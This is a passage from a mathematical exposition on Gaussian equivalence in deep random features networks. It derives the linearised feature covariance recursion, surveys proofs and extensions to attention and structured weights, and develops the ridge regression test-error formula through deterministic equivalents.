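The target has its own widths, weights and activation functions, and the same three steps give its covariance $\Psi^{\mathrm{lin}}$. The cross-covariance $\Phi^{\mathrm{lin}}$ is simpler if the two networks have independent weights. Each layer of the learner multiplies it on the right by $\kappa_{1,\ell}W_\ell^\top/\sqrt{k_{\ell-1}}$, and each layer of the target multiplies it on the left by the corresponding matrix. No noise term appears, because no unit of the learner is strongly correlated with any unit of the target. With

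$$A_L = \frac{\kappa_{1,L}W_L}{\sqrt{k_{L-1}}}\cdots\frac{\kappa_{1,2}W_2}{\sqrt{k_1}}\,\frac{\kappa_{1,1}W_1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

and the analogous product $A^\star$ for the target, the result is

$$\Phi^{\mathrm{lin}} = A^\star\,\Omega_0\,A_L^\top .$$

The two networks can have different depths. For a target without hidden layers, $A^\star$ is the identity. If the target and the learner share all their hidden layers, $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ both equal $\Omega$, and this formula does not apply.

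### Two hidden layers in full

For $L = 2$ the recursion gives

$$\Omega_2^{\mathrm{lin}} = \underbrace{\kappa_{1,2}^2\kappa_{1,1}^2\,\frac{W_2W_1\Omega_0W_1^\top W_2^\top}{k_1 d}}_{\text{linear in the input}} + \underbrace{\kappa_{1,2}^2\kappa_{*,1}^2\,\frac{W_2W_2^\top}{k_1}}_{\text{noise from layer 1}} + \underbrace{\kappa_{*,2}^2\,I}_{\text{noise from layer 2}} .$$

If the target has one hidden layer, the other two matrices are

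$$\Psi_1^{\mathrm{lin}} = (\kappa_{1,1}^\star)^2\,\frac{W_1^\star\Omega_0W_1^{\star\top}}{d} + (\kappa_{*,1}^\star)^2 I, \qquad \Phi^{\mathrm{lin}} = \kappa_{1,1}^\star\kappa_{1,1}\kappa_{1,2}\,\frac{W_1^\star\Omega_0W_1^\top W_2^\top}{d\sqrt{k_1}} .$$

The noise from layer 1 starts out independent across units. The second weight matrix then mixes it, so it reaches the features with covariance $W_2W_2^\top/k_1$ and is correlated across them. Only the last layer's noise stays independent.

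A narrow layer visibly affects the spectrum. If the first hidden layer has 500 units and the second has 1,000, the first two terms of $\Omega_2^{\mathrm{lin}}$ have rank at most 500, so at least half of the eigenvalues of $\Omega_2^{\mathrm{lin}}$ are exactly $\kappa_{*,2}^2$. Along the corresponding eigenvectors, the linearised features contain only the second layer's noise.

### The noisy linear network

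The noisy linear layer from the one-layer case extends directly. Set $\tilde h_0 = x$ and

$$\tilde h_\ell = \kappa_{1,\ell}\,\frac{W_\ell\,\tilde h_{\ell-1}}{\sqrt{k_{\ell-1}}} + \kappa_{*,\ell}\,\xi_\ell ,$$

where each $\xi_\ell$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian variables, drawn afresh for every layer and every input. The new noise is independent of $\tilde h_{\ell-1}$, so the two covariances add, which is exactly the second step of the recursion. The activations of this network therefore have covariance $\Omega_\ell^{\mathrm{lin}}$ at every layer. A second network of this kind with the target's weights, its own noise and the same inputs reproduces $\Psi^{\mathrm{lin}}$ and $\Phi^{\mathrm{lin}}$ too.

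A chain of linear maps is a linear map, so the whole network collapses to

$$\tilde h_L = A_L x + \zeta ,$$

where $\zeta$ is Gaussian noise with covariance $\Omega_L^{\mathrm{lin}} - A_L\Omega_0A_L^\top$. For two layers this covariance is the sum of the two noise terms above. To this approximation, a deep random features model has the same feature covariance as a single linear layer with correlated noise, and depth only changes the matrix $A_L$ and the noise.

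As in the one-layer case, the noise represents the part of the features that is uncorrelated with every linear function of the input, and the real network has no such randomness.

### How much of the variance stays linear

Take a sign network with $\Omega_0 = I$ and unit weight variance in every layer. The square of a sign is 1, so $r_\ell = 1$ throughout, and every layer has $\kappa_1^2 = 2/\pi \approx 0.637$ and $\kappa_*^2 \approx 0.363$. After one layer, 0.637 of the features' average variance is linear in the input. After two layers the three terms of $\Omega_2^{\mathrm{lin}}$ contribute 0.405, 0.231 and 0.363. In general the linear share is

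$$\left(\frac{2}{\pi}\right)^{L},$$

or 0.637, 0.405, 0.258 and 0.164 for one to four layers. At ten layers it is about 1%.

For other activation functions, let $S_\ell$ be the average variance per feature that is linear in the input, and $N_\ell$ the average noise variance. The recursion implies

$$S_\ell = \kappa_{1,\ell}^2\Delta_\ell\, S_{\ell-1}, \qquad N_\ell = \kappa_{1,\ell}^2\Delta_\ell\, N_{\ell-1} + \kappa_{*,\ell}^2 ,$$

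with $S_0 = \operatorname{tr}(\Omega_0)/d$ and $N_0 = 0$. The weights and the slope scale the signal and the earlier noise by the same factor, and then the layer adds noise of its own. The linear share $s_\ell = S_\ell/(S_\ell+N_\ell)$ therefore obeys

$$s_\ell = s_{\ell-1}\left(1 - \frac{\kappa_{*,\ell}^2}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_\ell(z)^2]}\right).$$

The bracket is the linear share of a single layer at variance $r_\ell$. It is below 1 unless $\sigma_\ell$ is linear, so every nonlinear layer lowers the overall share. Larger weights cannot restore it, because they amplify the noise from earlier layers as much as the signal.

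The noise itself can nevertheless fall. Schröder and colleagues pointed this out for tanh in 2023. The derivative of tanh is $1-\tanh^2$, so here $\kappa_{1,\ell} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[\tanh(z)^2]$, and a single integral per layer is enough. With $\Omega_0 = I$ and unit weight variance, the values are:

| Layer | Pre-activation variance $r_\ell$ | Feature variance | Linear part $S_\ell$ | Noise $N_\ell$ | Linear share |
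|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.394 | 0.367 | 0.0274 | 93.0% |
| 2 | 0.394 | 0.236 | 0.214 | 0.0226 | 90.5% |
| 3 | 0.236 | 0.167 | 0.149 | 0.0181 | 89.1% |
| 4 | 0.167 | 0.128 | 0.113 | 0.0149 | 88.3% |

The noise falls by 46% and the linear part by 69% from the first layer to the fourth. The linear part's share drops by less at each successive layer because the pre-activations shrink towards zero, where tanh is almost linear.

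### The step that is not a derivation

The one-layer derivation depends on the first layer's pre-activations being exactly Gaussian. From the second layer on, the pre-activations are weighted sums of non-Gaussian activations. In a sign network, for example, every activation is either $-1$ or $1$. Applying the one-layer formula again means treating these activations as Gaussian, which Cui and colleagues call a strong assumption.

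We can expect it to work because, by the central limit theorem, a sum of many weakly dependent terms, none of them dominant, is close to Gaussian. Cumulants, which are combinations of a variable's moments, measure how close, since all of them beyond the second are zero for a Gaussian. If we add $k$ independent variables equal to $\pm1$ and divide by $\sqrt k$, the fourth cumulant is $-2/k$, or $-0.004$ for $k = 500$. The activations of a layer are not independent, since they are all functions of the same input. Cui and colleagues rely on a calculation from physics in which the cumulants of order four and above still vanish as the layers grow wider.

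As in the one-layer case, an accuracy of $1/\sqrt d$ is enough for the diagonal entries of $\Omega_\ell$, but the off-diagonal entries must be accurate to about $1/d$, so a rough central limit theorem would not be enough.

Cui and colleagues tested the formula on networks with input dimension and all widths equal to 500. They estimated the covariance at layers 4 and 7 from 100,000 Gaussian inputs and compared it with the recursion. The squared Frobenius norm of the difference, divided by that of the estimated covariance, was about 0.005 for tanh, 0.008 for sign and 0.004 for erf, an S-shaped function similar to tanh. The unsquared norm of the difference was therefore about 6 to 9% of the norm of the estimated covariance.

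Some of this discrepancy comes from estimating the covariance from a finite sample. In the sign network, every feature vector has squared length exactly 500, so an estimate from 100,000 samples has an expected squared error of about $500^2/100{,}000 = 2.5$. For isotropic inputs, the recursion gives a squared covariance norm of about 830 at layer 4. Sampling therefore accounts for 0.003 of the 0.008 relative error.

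The comparison used a single width, so it does not show how the error changes as the network grows. In another experiment, they found that the output distribution over inputs of random sign and tanh networks with three and nine hidden layers approached a Gaussian as the dimension rose from 10 to about 1,000. For three tanh layers, they also measured the fourth, sixth and eighth cumulants, which all shrank towards zero.

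### The proof for two layers

Schröder and colleagues supplied the missing proof for two hidden layers in 2024. Their theorem bounds the Frobenius norm of $\Omega_2 - \Omega_2^{\mathrm{lin}}$ by a quantity of order 1, up to factors smaller than any power of the dimension, and does the same for $\Psi$ and $\Phi$. The proof uses different methods for the off-diagonal and diagonal entries because they need different accuracy.

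Take two units of the second layer with independent weight rows $u$ and $v$, and let $F = u^\top h_1/\sqrt{k_1}$ and $G = v^\top h_1/\sqrt{k_1}$ be their pre-activations. The corresponding off-diagonal entry of $\Omega_2$ is $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_2(F)\sigma_2(G)]$. The tool for it is the Wiener chaos expansion, which does for functions of a whole Gaussian vector what Hermite polynomials do for functions of one variable. It splits such a function into uncorrelated pieces of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on, plus a constant. The size of the degree-$p$ piece depends on the function's average $p$-th derivatives. For standard Gaussian inputs and functions with mean zero, this gives

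$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_2(F)\sigma_2(G)] = \sum_{p\ge1}\frac{1}{p!}\,\Big\langle \mathbb{E}\,D^p\sigma_2(F),\ \mathbb{E}\,D^p\sigma_2(G)\Big\rangle ,$$

where $D^p$ stands for the array of all $p$-th partial derivatives with respect to the input, and the brackets multiply two arrays entry by entry and add up the results.

Next comes the chain rule. Differentiating $\sigma_2(F)$ several times produces many terms, and they differ in how many of the derivatives fall on $\sigma_2$ itself. The terms in which $\sigma_2$ is differentiated only once, for both units, add up over all $p$ to approximately

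$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_2'(F)]\;\mathbb{E}[\sigma_2'(G)]\;\frac{u^\top\Omega_1v}{k_1}.$$

This is the linear term of the recursion, with the true $\Omega_1$ in place of $\Omega_1^{\mathrm{lin}}$, because the average slope equals the linear coefficient. The remaining terms contain products of inner products between different weight rows. Each inner product is about $1/\sqrt d$, and Schröder and colleagues show that these terms contribute about $1/d$ in total. Replacing $\Omega_1$ by $\Omega_1^{\mathrm{lin}}$ adds another $1/d$ of error, by the one-layer result.

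On the diagonal $u$ and $v$ are the same row, and the inner products are no longer all small. Here the proof uses Stein's method, which measures how far a variable is from being Gaussian. A variable $N$ with mean zero and variance $s^2$ is Gaussian exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}[N f(N)] = s^2\,\mathbb{E}[f'(N)]$$

for every smooth bounded function $f$ with bounded derivative. For the pre-activation $F$, integration by parts gives a similar identity, $\mathbb{E}[F f(F)] = \mathbb{E}[T f'(F)]$. The number $s^2$ has become a random quantity $T$, built from the derivatives of $F$, whose mean is the variance of $F$. If $F$ were linear in the input, $T$ would be constant and $F$ exactly Gaussian. The less $T$ varies, the closer $F$ is to Gaussian. Schröder and colleagues prove that its standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt d$, so $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_2(F)^2]$ is within about $1/\sqrt d$ of its Gaussian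 value.

The squared errors then add up to order 1, as they did for one layer.

The written proof covers smooth odd activation functions such as tanh. The paper describes the argument for other mean-zero activation functions as similar but more tedious. The sign function has a jump, so the evidence for the sign network above is numerical beyond the first layer.

### More than two layers

Schröder and colleagues conjecture that the same bound holds for any larger fixed depth. For three layers, a natural approach would be to replace all the second layer's pre-activations with a jointly Gaussian vector. The remaining layers would then form a two-layer network with Gaussian inputs, which the theorem covers. But the two-layer proof applies Stein's method to only two pre-activations at a time, and the bound it uses grows with the number of variables. A whole layer has about as many variables as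 the input has dimensions, so the errors would need much finer control.

In 2023, Schröder and colleagues found a deterministic equivalent, valid at any fixed depth, for the sample covariance of the activations rather than the population covariance $\Omega_\ell$. They kept the training inputs fixed and averaged over the random weights one layer at a time. They showed that, when the widths, dimension and sample size are equal, the sample covariance has the eigenvalue distribution it would have if the population covariance were $\Omega_\ell^{\mathrm{lin}}$. This rules out a large error in the overall spectrum. It does not show that $\Omega_\ell^{\mathrm{lin}}$ matches the entries or eigenvectors of $\Omega_\ell$ for the particular weights drawn, and the paper leaves open whether one can recover the population covariance from the sample covariance.

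*Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models* (2025) proves a deep Gaussian equivalence principle in the proportional regime. The proof uses induction to show that a network with $L$ layers has the same Bayes-optimal error as a suitably adjusted one with $L-1$ layers. The Bayes-optimal error is the lowest average error any method can reach if it knows the target's architecture but not its weights. The result confirms the formula Cui and colleagues conjectured for this error. Because the error is averaged over random targets, showing that two such errors are equal does not by itself bound $\Omega_\ell - \Omega_\ell^{\mathrm{lin}}$ for one fixed set of weights.

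### Attention and convolutional networks

Recent work extends the one-layer idea to attention, the part of a transformer that mixes information between positions in a sequence. An attention layer computes a score for every pair of positions, exponentiates the scores and divides each row by its sum. The division makes the entries in a row depend on one another, so the derivation for functions that act on each coordinate separately no longer applies. Hayase, Collins and Karakida (2025), in *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention*, controlled the fluctuations of the row sums and linearised the exponential. They proved that a linear model gives the limiting distribution of the attention matrix's singular values, provided the factor multiplying the scores stays of constant order. The squared singular values do not follow the Marchenko–Pastur law that earlier work had assumed.

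*Gaussian Equivalence for Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2026) extends this to layers with several attention matrices in parallel. Replacing the attention weights with rescaled scores plus Gaussian noise leaves the limiting spectrum of the layer's centred output unchanged. The paper uses this result to predict how well a linear readout learns from frozen attention features, the attention counterpart of a random features model. Both results concern limiting spectra, which is weaker than approximating the covariance matrix itself for given weights.

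For convolutional networks, "Gaussian equivalence" can refer to a different result. In *Gaussian equivalence for CNN with non-Gaussian weights*, Bassetti and De Palma (2026) prove that, for fixed inputs, the network's output becomes Gaussian over random draws of the weights as the number of channels goes to infinity. The recursion needs a result for fixed weights and random inputs.

### Weights with structure

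So far all entries of a weight matrix have been independent with the same variance. Schröder and colleagues relax this in their 2024 paper. The rows of $W_\ell$ are still independent of each other, but the entries within a row now have a covariance matrix $C_\ell = \mathbb{E}[ww^\top]$. Networks with Gaussian weights of this kind are called Gaussian rainbow networks. The update of $\Omega_\ell^{\mathrm{lin}}$ keeps its form, and only the variance of the pre-activations changes:

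$$r_\ell = \frac{\operatorname{tr}\big(C_\ell\,\Omega_{\ell-1}^{\mathrm{lin}}\big)}{k_{\ell-1}} .$$

With $C_\ell = \Delta_\ell I$ this is the earlier rule. (The paper includes the factor $1/\sqrt{k_{\ell-1}}$ in the weights, so its formula is $r_\ell = \operatorname{Tr}[C_\ell\Omega_{\ell-1}^{\mathrm{lin}}]$ when $C_\ell$ is the covariance of those rescaled rows.)

The trace measures how well the weights line up with the directions in which the previous layer varies. Suppose half the input directions have variance 1.6 and the other half 0.4. Weights with variance 1 in every direction give $r = 1$. If the weights have variance 1.6 and 0.4 in the same two halves, $r$ rises to 1.36, and swapping the two weight variances lowers it to 0.64. We can no longer compute all the $r_\ell$ in advance, because each depends on the previous layer's covariance matrix.

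All rows of a layer must still share the same $C_\ell$. Otherwise the units would have different pre-activation variances and hence different coefficients, and the noise term would no longer be a multiple of the identity.

Weights may also be correlated between layers. This adds no term to the recursion, because the formula for $\Omega_2^{\mathrm{lin}}$ contains the actual matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, whose product already reflects any relation between them. Averages over the weights enter only through $r_\ell$. Schröder and colleagues allow row $i$ of one layer to be correlated only with row $i$ of another. Row $i$ of $W_1$ affects only one row and one column of $\Omega_1$, which is too little to change the variance of a pre-activation in the second layer.

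Without this restriction, the rule for $r_\ell$ can fail. Suppose the layers have the same width as the input, the first uses the sign function, and $W_2$ is the transpose of $W_1$. Each row of $W_2$ is then a column of $W_1$ and is correlated with every first-layer unit. For isotropic inputs and unit weight variance, the second layer's pre-activations have a variance of about $2\kappa_1^2 + \kappa_*^2 = 1.64$, while the formula with $C_2 = I$ gives 1.

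Correlation between the target and the learner does change the recursion. Suppose both networks have the same widths, and row $i$ of the target's $W_\ell^\star$ is correlated with row $i$ of the learner's $W_\ell$. Unit $i$ of the target and unit $i$ of the learner then have a correlation of order 1, while all other pairs remain nearly uncorrelated. The diagonal of $\Phi$ now needs a correction for the same reason as the diagonal of $\Omega$:

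$$\Phi_\ell^{\mathrm{lin}} = \kappa_{1,\ell}^\star\,\kappa_{1,\ell}\,\frac{W_\ell^\star\,\Phi_{\ell-1}^{\mathrm{lin}}\,W_\ell^\top}{k_{\ell-1}} + \nu_\ell\, I, \qquad \nu_\ell = \mathbb{E}[\sigma_\ell^\star(z^\star)\,\sigma_\ell(z)] - \kappa_{1,\ell}^\star\,\kappa_{1,\ell}\,\mathbb{E}[z^\star z].$$

Here $z^\star$ and $z$ are jointly Gaussian with the variances of the two pre-activations. Their covariance is $\operatorname{tr}(\check C_\ell\,\Phi_{\ell-1}^{\mathrm{lin}})/k_{\ell-1}$, where $\check C_\ell = \mathbb{E}[w\,w^{\star\top}]$ is the covariance between matching rows. The coefficient $\nu_\ell$ is the covariance between the residuals of the two activation functions' linear fits, so in the noisy linear model the two networks share part of their noise.

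For two sign functions whose pre-activations have correlation $\rho$, it is

$$\nu = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\arcsin\rho - \rho\right),$$

which is 0.015 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.14 at $\rho = 0.9$. Moderately similar weights thus add almost nothing beyond the linear term. At $\rho = 1$ the coefficient reaches 0.363, the full $\kappa_*^2$, and if all hidden weights and activation functions agree, $\Phi^{\mathrm{lin}}$ becomes $\Omega^{\mathrm{lin}}$, as it should. If one network is deeper than the other, its additional layers have no partner and contribute only their linear factor.

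Schröder and colleagues combined several of these correlations in one experiment. The learner had three hidden tanh layers of width 1,000, with $W_1 = W_2$ and a third weight matrix whose row covariance depended on $W_1$. Its first-layer weights were also correlated with those of the target, which had one hidden tanh layer. The eigenvalues of some row covariances decayed as a power law, and the experiment covered four decay rates. At every rate, the learning curve predicted from the recursion closely matched the simulated test errors. The network is one layer deeper than the theorem covers, so the agreement supports the conjecture, although test errors check the underlying covariance matrices only indirectly.

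## From covariance to the ridge regression learning curve

The recursion approximates the three population covariances $\Omega$, $\Psi$ and $\Phi$. These covariances determine the test error of any given readout, but the ridge regression readout depends on the training set. In the proportional regime, nearly all training sets of the same size lead to almost the same test error, and a formula in the three covariances gives its value.

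### Where the training set enters

The ridge solution contains the inverse matrix

$$G = \left(\frac{XX^\top}{k} + \lambda I\right)^{-1}.$$

In random matrix theory, $G$ is the resolvent of $XX^\top/k$ at $-\lambda$, where the resolvent of a symmetric matrix $A$ at a number $z$ is $(A - zI)^{-1}$. It has the same eigenvectors as $XX^\top/k$, with each eigenvalue $s$ replaced by $1/(s+\lambda)$. If the target and the learner share their features and the labels have no noise, the fitted readout is $\hat\theta = (I - \lambda G)\,\theta_\star$. Each eigenvalue of $\lambda G$ is then the fraction of the true weight that ridge regression loses along the corresponding eigenvector.

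In general the target has its own features. Put their values on the training inputs into a $k^\star \times n$ matrix $Z$, with one column per input, and the label noise into a vector $\xi$. The solution is then

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt k}\, G X\left(\frac{Z^\top\theta_\star}{\sqrt{k^\star}} + \xi\right).$$

Insert this into the earlier expression for the squared error and average over the label noise:

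$$\epsilon_g = \rho + \tau^2 + \frac{\theta_\star^\top Z X^\top G\,\Omega\, G X Z^\top\theta_\star}{k^\star k^2} + \frac{\tau^2}{k^2}\operatorname{tr}\!\big(X^\top G\,\Omega\, G X\big) - \frac{2\,\theta_\star^\top \Phi\, G X Z^\top\theta_\star}{k^\star k}.$$

The last three terms still depend on the training inputs through $G$, $X$ and $Z$. To predict the test error, we need a non-random value for each term.

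### The deterministic equivalent

A deterministic equivalent of $G$ is a non-random matrix $M$ that can replace $G$ inside normalised traces and quadratic forms. For any fixed matrix $A$ and fixed vectors $a$ and $b$ of bounded size,

$$\frac1k\operatorname{tr}(AG) \approx \frac1k\operatorname{tr}(AM), \qquad a^\top G\, b \approx a^\top M\, b .$$

The two matrices themselves do not become close. Liao and Mahoney explain this with a random vector of $n$ independent entries, which typically lies about $\sqrt n$ from its mean, even though the average of its entries is close to the expected value.

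Write $\langle A\rangle$ for $\operatorname{tr}(A)/k$. (From here on, $m$ no longer stands for the covariance between signal and prediction.) For a given $\lambda$, let $m$ be the positive solution of

$$\frac1m = \lambda + \Big\langle \Omega\Big(I + \frac nk\, m\,\Omega\Big)^{-1}\Big\rangle ,$$

and set

$$M = \Big(\lambda I + \frac nk\,\lambda m\,\Omega\Big)^{-1}.$$

There is exactly one such $m$, because if we multiply the equation by $m$ and move the trace to the left, the left side falls as $m$ grows while the right side, $\lambda m$, rises.

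A change of variable shows what these formulas do. With $\mu = k/(nm)$, they become

$$\lambda M = \mu\,(\Omega + \mu I)^{-1}, \qquad \lambda m = 1 - \frac1n\operatorname{tr}\!\big[\Omega(\Omega+\mu I)^{-1}\big].$$

With unlimited data and a penalty $\mu$, ridge regression would lose a fraction $\mu/(\omega+\mu)$ of the true weight along a direction with variance $\omega$. $\lambda M$ contains this same fraction for each direction, so on average a finite training set acts like unlimited data with a different penalty. The penalty we actually apply is $\lambda k/n$ on the same scale, and $\mu$ is larger than this by a factor of $1/(\lambda m)$. The trace in the formula for $\lambda m$ is the effective number of parameters in the fit, so $\lambda m$ falls as this number grows relative to $n$.

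The earlier example has 2,000 samples of 1,000 independent features with unit variance and a penalty of 0.4, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0.8$. The equation for $\mu$ reduces to $\mu^2 + 0.1\mu - 0.4 = 0$, so $\mu = 0.584$ and $\lambda m = 0.684$. The deterministic equivalent is a multiple of the identity, so it has the same loss in every direction, 37%, which is the average loss in the actual fit. The population covariance gives a loss of 29%.

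### The formula for the test error

In their 2024 paper, Schröder and colleagues proved that the test error is close to

$$\frac{1}{1-D}\;\frac{\theta_\star^\top\big[\Psi - \tfrac nk\,\lambda m\,\Phi\,(M+\lambda M^2)\,\Phi^\top\big]\theta_\star}{k^\star} \;+\; \frac{D}{1-D}\,\tau^2 \;+\; \tau^2, \qquad D = \frac nk(\lambda m)^2\langle\Omega M\Omega M\rangle .$$

(They leave out the final $\tau^2$, which is the noise in the test label itself.)

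The formula is simpler in terms of $\mu$. Let $\varphi = \Phi^\top\theta_\star/\sqrt{k^\star}$, the vector of covariances between the learner's features and the target's signal. Then

$$\epsilon_g \approx \frac{B + \tau^2}{1 - D}, \qquad D = \frac1n\operatorname{tr}\!\big[\Omega^2(\Omega+\mu I)^{-2}\big],$$

$$B = \rho - \varphi^\top\big[(\Omega+\mu I)^{-1} + \mu\,(\Omega+\mu I)^{-2}\big]\varphi .$$

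$B$ is the error, excluding label noise, of ridge regression with unlimited data and penalty $\mu$. Its weights are $(\Omega+\mu I)^{-1}\varphi$, and expanding the squared error of this fit gives the expression for $B$. Averaging the fitted readout over many training sets would give the same weights, so $B$ is the bias. This bias includes the part of the target that no linear readout of the features can represent.

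The remaining error arises because the readout varies between training sets. The random choice of inputs contributes $BD/(1-D)$, and the noise in the training labels contributes $\tau^2D/(1-D)$. The number $D$ is always below 1, and the error is large when $D$ is close to 1.

In the example, with noiseless labels and a signal variance of 1, $B = 0.136$ and $D = 0.199$, so the test error is 0.170. Using the population covariance and the penalty of 0.4 would give 0.082, less than half as much. Liao and Mahoney derive the case of independent features separately. Their formula contains a derivative, and it also gives 0.170 if we take that derivative with respect to the penalty, which reverses the sign of their printed expression for the derivative.

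The formula depends on both the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $\Omega$, because the bias depends on how $\varphi$ is spread over the eigenvectors. A theorem about eigenvalues alone would not be enough for a fixed target.

### Assumptions and accuracy

The theorem requires a fixed penalty and features with mean zero. It also requires the largest eigenvalues of $\Omega$ and $\Psi$ and the largest singular value of $\Phi$ to stay bounded. Features with nonzero means would add a rank-one term to the sample covariance and make the formulas much longer.

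The main condition is concentration, meaning that any function of the whole matrix $X$ or $Z$ that is 1-Lipschitz in Frobenius norm must have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian variable whose width does not depend on $n$. Gaussian inputs and Lipschitz activation functions guarantee this if the weight matrices have bounded norm. The weights do not have to be random. The label noise may be correlated between samples, and only its average variance affects the result.

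The bound of about $1/\sqrt n$ on the formula's error holds when $n$, $k$ and $k^\star$ are comparable. If they differ more, it becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\min}}\left(1 + \frac{\max}{\min}\right),$$

where min and max are the smallest and largest of the three numbers. The formula therefore still gives the leading behaviour if the ratio of the largest to the smallest is well below the square root of the smallest.

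Jointly Gaussian features with the same covariances also satisfy the assumptions, so the formula gives them the same error. The theorem therefore proves Gaussian equivalence for ridge regression, which Loureiro and colleagues had conjectured for general feature maps.

### The proof, step by step

Let $h_i$ be the feature vector of training sample $i$. For a fixed matrix $A$, the quadratic form $h_i^\top A h_i$ has mean $\operatorname{tr}(\Omega A)$ and typically deviates from it by about the Frobenius norm of $A$. For example, with 1,000 independent standard Gaussian features and $A = I$, the squared length of $h_i$ is about $1000 \pm 45$. After division by $k$, the quadratic form is nearly the same for every sample.

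**Leaving one sample out.** This does not apply directly to $h_i^\top G h_i$, because $G$ depends on $h_i$. Let $G_{-i}$ be the resolvent without sample $i$. The standard formula for the inverse of a matrix after a rank-one change gives

$$G h_i = \frac{G_{-i}h_i}{1 + h_i^\top G_{-i}h_i/k} .$$

Now $h_i$ and $G_{-i}$ are independent, so $h_i^\top G_{-i}h_i/k$ is close to $\langle\Omega G_{-i}\rangle$. Removing one sample out of thousands hardly changes this trace, so it is also close to $\langle\Omega G\rangle$. The denominator is therefore nearly the same for all samples, and $\lambda m$ is the limit of its inverse:

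$$\lambda m \approx \frac{1}{1+\langle\Omega G\rangle} .$$

The same factor relates training error to test error. The residual of sample $i$ in the full fit is about $\lambda m$ times its residual when we fit without that sample. The average squared training residual is therefore about $(\lambda m)^2$ times the test error. In the example, the training error is $0.684^2 \times 0.170 \approx 0.080$. Generalised cross-validation, a common method for choosing the penalty, uses this relation to estimate the test error from the training residuals.

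**The self-consistent equation.** By the definition of $G$,

$$I = \lambda G + \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^n G h_i h_i^\top .$$

In each term of the sum, replace $Gh_i$ by $\lambda m\,G_{-i}h_i$ and average over $h_i$, which turns $h_ih_i^\top$ into $\Omega$. Averaged over the training inputs, the identity becomes

$$I \approx \mathbb{E}[G]\left(\lambda I + \frac nk\,\lambda m\,\Omega\right),$$

so $\mathbb{E}[G] \approx M$. Putting $M$ in place of $G$ in the expression for $\lambda m$ then gives the scalar equation for $m$. Strictly, the argument shows only that the true trace nearly satisfies this equation. Schröder and colleagues also prove that the equation is stable, meaning that any number that nearly satisfies it is close to $m$. Normalised traces of $G$ fluctuate by only about $1/n$ between training sets, so what holds for the average of $G$ also holds for a single draw.

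**Products.** The test error contains products such as $GXZ^\top$. We know that $G \approx M$ and that $XZ^\top/n$ is an average with mean $\Phi^\top$, so it is tempting to multiply the two approximations. But this gives the wrong answer. Write the product as a sum over samples and apply the leave-one-out formula to each term:

$$\frac{GXZ^\top}{n} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n G h_i h_i^{\star\top} \approx \lambda m\, M\,\Phi^\top ,$$

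where $h_i^\star$ is the target's feature vector for sample $i$. The factor $\lambda m$ appears because $G$ and $X$ come from the same samples. Where the training features happen to vary more, $XX^\top$ is larger and $G$ is smaller, so their fluctuations partly cancel. In the example, the fit keeps 63% of the true weight on average. Without the factor $\lambda m$ we would predict 92%, more than the 71% that the same penalty allows with unlimited data.

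Two copies of $G$ need a correction for the same reason. When both resolvents depend on the same sample, the leave-one-out formula produces an additional term, and the trace appears on both sides of the resulting equation:

$$\langle GAG\,\Omega\rangle \approx \langle MAM\,\Omega\rangle + D\,\langle GAG\,\Omega\rangle, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \langle GAG\,\Omega\rangle \approx \frac{\langle MAM\,\Omega\rangle}{1-D} .$$

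This produces the factor $1/(1-D)$ in the test error. When $\Omega = A = I$, the correction is the difference between the average of a square and the square of an average. In the example, it raises the result by 25%.

The hardest term is $ZX^\top G\,\Omega\,GXZ^\top$, which combines two resolvents with both sets of features. It is a double sum over samples $i$ and $j$. The terms with $i = j$ are quadratic forms. For the terms with $i \neq j$, the proof removes both samples from the resolvents.

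If the target and the learner share their features, $Z = X$ and simple algebra removes this difficulty, so many earlier proofs cover only that case. According to Schröder and colleagues, a common alternative is to rewrite such products as blocks of the inverse of a larger matrix. Adlam and Pennington (2020) needed up to $16 \times 16$ blocks to do this for a single random layer.

### Averaging over the weights instead

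The proof above fixes the weights and uses the randomness of the inputs, whereas in 2023 Schröder and colleagues had fixed the training inputs and used the randomness of the weights.

Let $X_\ell$ be the $k_\ell \times n$ matrix of layer-$\ell$ activations on the training inputs, with $X_0$ for the inputs themselves. For a fixed $X_{\ell-1}$, the rows of $X_\ell$ are independent, because each unit has its own weights. The $n \times n$ matrix $K_\ell = X_\ell^\top X_\ell/k_\ell$ is then also a sample covariance, in which the units play the role of the samples. The one-layer linearisation applies with weights and inputs exchanged. For unit weight variance, the covariance of a row is approximately

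$$\kappa_{1,\ell}^2\,K_{\ell-1} + \kappa_{*,\ell}^2\, I .$$

The deterministic equivalent then relates the resolvents of two successive layers:

$$\big(K_\ell + \lambda_\ell I\big)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{\kappa_{1,\ell}^2\,\lambda_\ell\, g_\ell}\,\big(K_{\ell-1} + \lambda_{\ell-1} I\big)^{-1}, \qquad \lambda_{\ell-1} = \frac{\kappa_{*,\ell}^2 + 1/g_\ell}{\kappa_{1,\ell}^2} .$$

Here $g_\ell$ is the normalised trace of the $k_\ell \times k_\ell$ resolvent $(X_\ell X_\ell^\top/k_\ell + \lambda_\ell I)^{-1}$. The approximation has the same form as before, but the penalty is different, and the noise coefficient contributes to it. Starting from $\lambda_L = \lambda$, we repeat the step until only the raw inputs remain.

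The repetition works at any fixed depth because the condition on the data carries over from layer to layer. This condition requires the training inputs to have nearly equal lengths and be nearly orthogonal, meaning that every entry of $X_0^\top X_0/d$ is within about $1/\sqrt n$ of the corresponding entry of a multiple of the identity. Schröder and colleagues prove that the activations $X_1$ then satisfy the same condition with a new multiple. Their method requires independent Gaussian weights, whereas the 2024 theorem allows any weight matrices of bounded norm.

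Fan and Wang (2020), in *Spectra of the conjugate kernel and neural tangent kernel for linear-width neural networks*, used the same layer-by-layer argument to find eigenvalue distributions. Schröder and colleagues extended it to traces with an arbitrary fixed matrix $A$, which also depend on the eigenvectors.

They applied the result to a target that shares all its hidden layers with the learner and has independent standard Gaussian readout weights. As Schröder and colleagues derive in their appendix, the error of the readout is then

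$$\hat\theta - \theta_\star = -\lambda G\,\theta_\star + \frac{1}{\sqrt k}\,GX\xi ,$$

and the test error, averaged over $\theta_\star$ and the noise, is exactly

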